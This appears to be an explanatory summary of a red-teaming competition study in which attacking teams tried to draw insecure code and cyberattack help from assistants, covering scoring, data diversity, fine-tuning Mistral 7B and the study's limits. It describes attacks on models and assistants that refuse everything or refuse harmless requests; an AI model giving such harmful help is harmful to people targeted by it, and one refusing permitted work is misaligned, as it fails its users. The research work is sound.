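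The scoring rewarded diverse attacks and useful defenders as well as wins. An attacker's score was its success rate multiplied by the diversity of its successful attacks, so a team that won 30% of its conversations with a diversity of 80 scored higher than one that won 40% with a diversity of 50. A defender's score was its success rate multiplied by the fourth power of its usefulness. An assistant that lost a tenth of its usefulness therefore lost about a third of its score, which discouraged teams from building assistants that refused everything.

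Having several teams made the data more varied. The average distance in meaning between two conversations was 0.290 when they involved the same attacking team and 0.321 when they involved different ones. The difference was smaller for defending teams (0.311 for the same team and 0.328 for different ones). Attackers still converged to some extent because most of them concentrated in the later rounds on insecure code, which was easier to obtain than help with cyberattacks.

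Goyal and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral 7B on conversations in which the assistant behaved well. After training on 9,942 conversations without insecure code, the model wrote secure code 86.0% of the time on a standard test, up from 72.6%. After training on 13,336 conversations without harmful help, it refused 73.9% of requests related to cyberattacks, up from 57.1%. The headline improvements of 18.47% and 29.42% are relative to the starting scores, while the gains in percentage points are 13.4 and 16.8.

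We can't tell how much of this is due to the competition, because the main results include no model trained on human-written conversations, on one team's data or on ordinary synthetic refusals, any of which might have produced similar gains. The results also don't show how often the fine-tuned model refuses harmless requests, although the competition itself measured usefulness for the defenders.

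The labels were uncertain too. Three experts judged whether the assistant had helped with an attack, and the paper gives their votes for 3,900 conversations. A majority saw harmful help in 593 of these, but in 369 of the 593, one of the three disagreed. Hard cases are often hard for people to label, so a developer who collects more of them may have to accept more wrong labels or pay for more checking.
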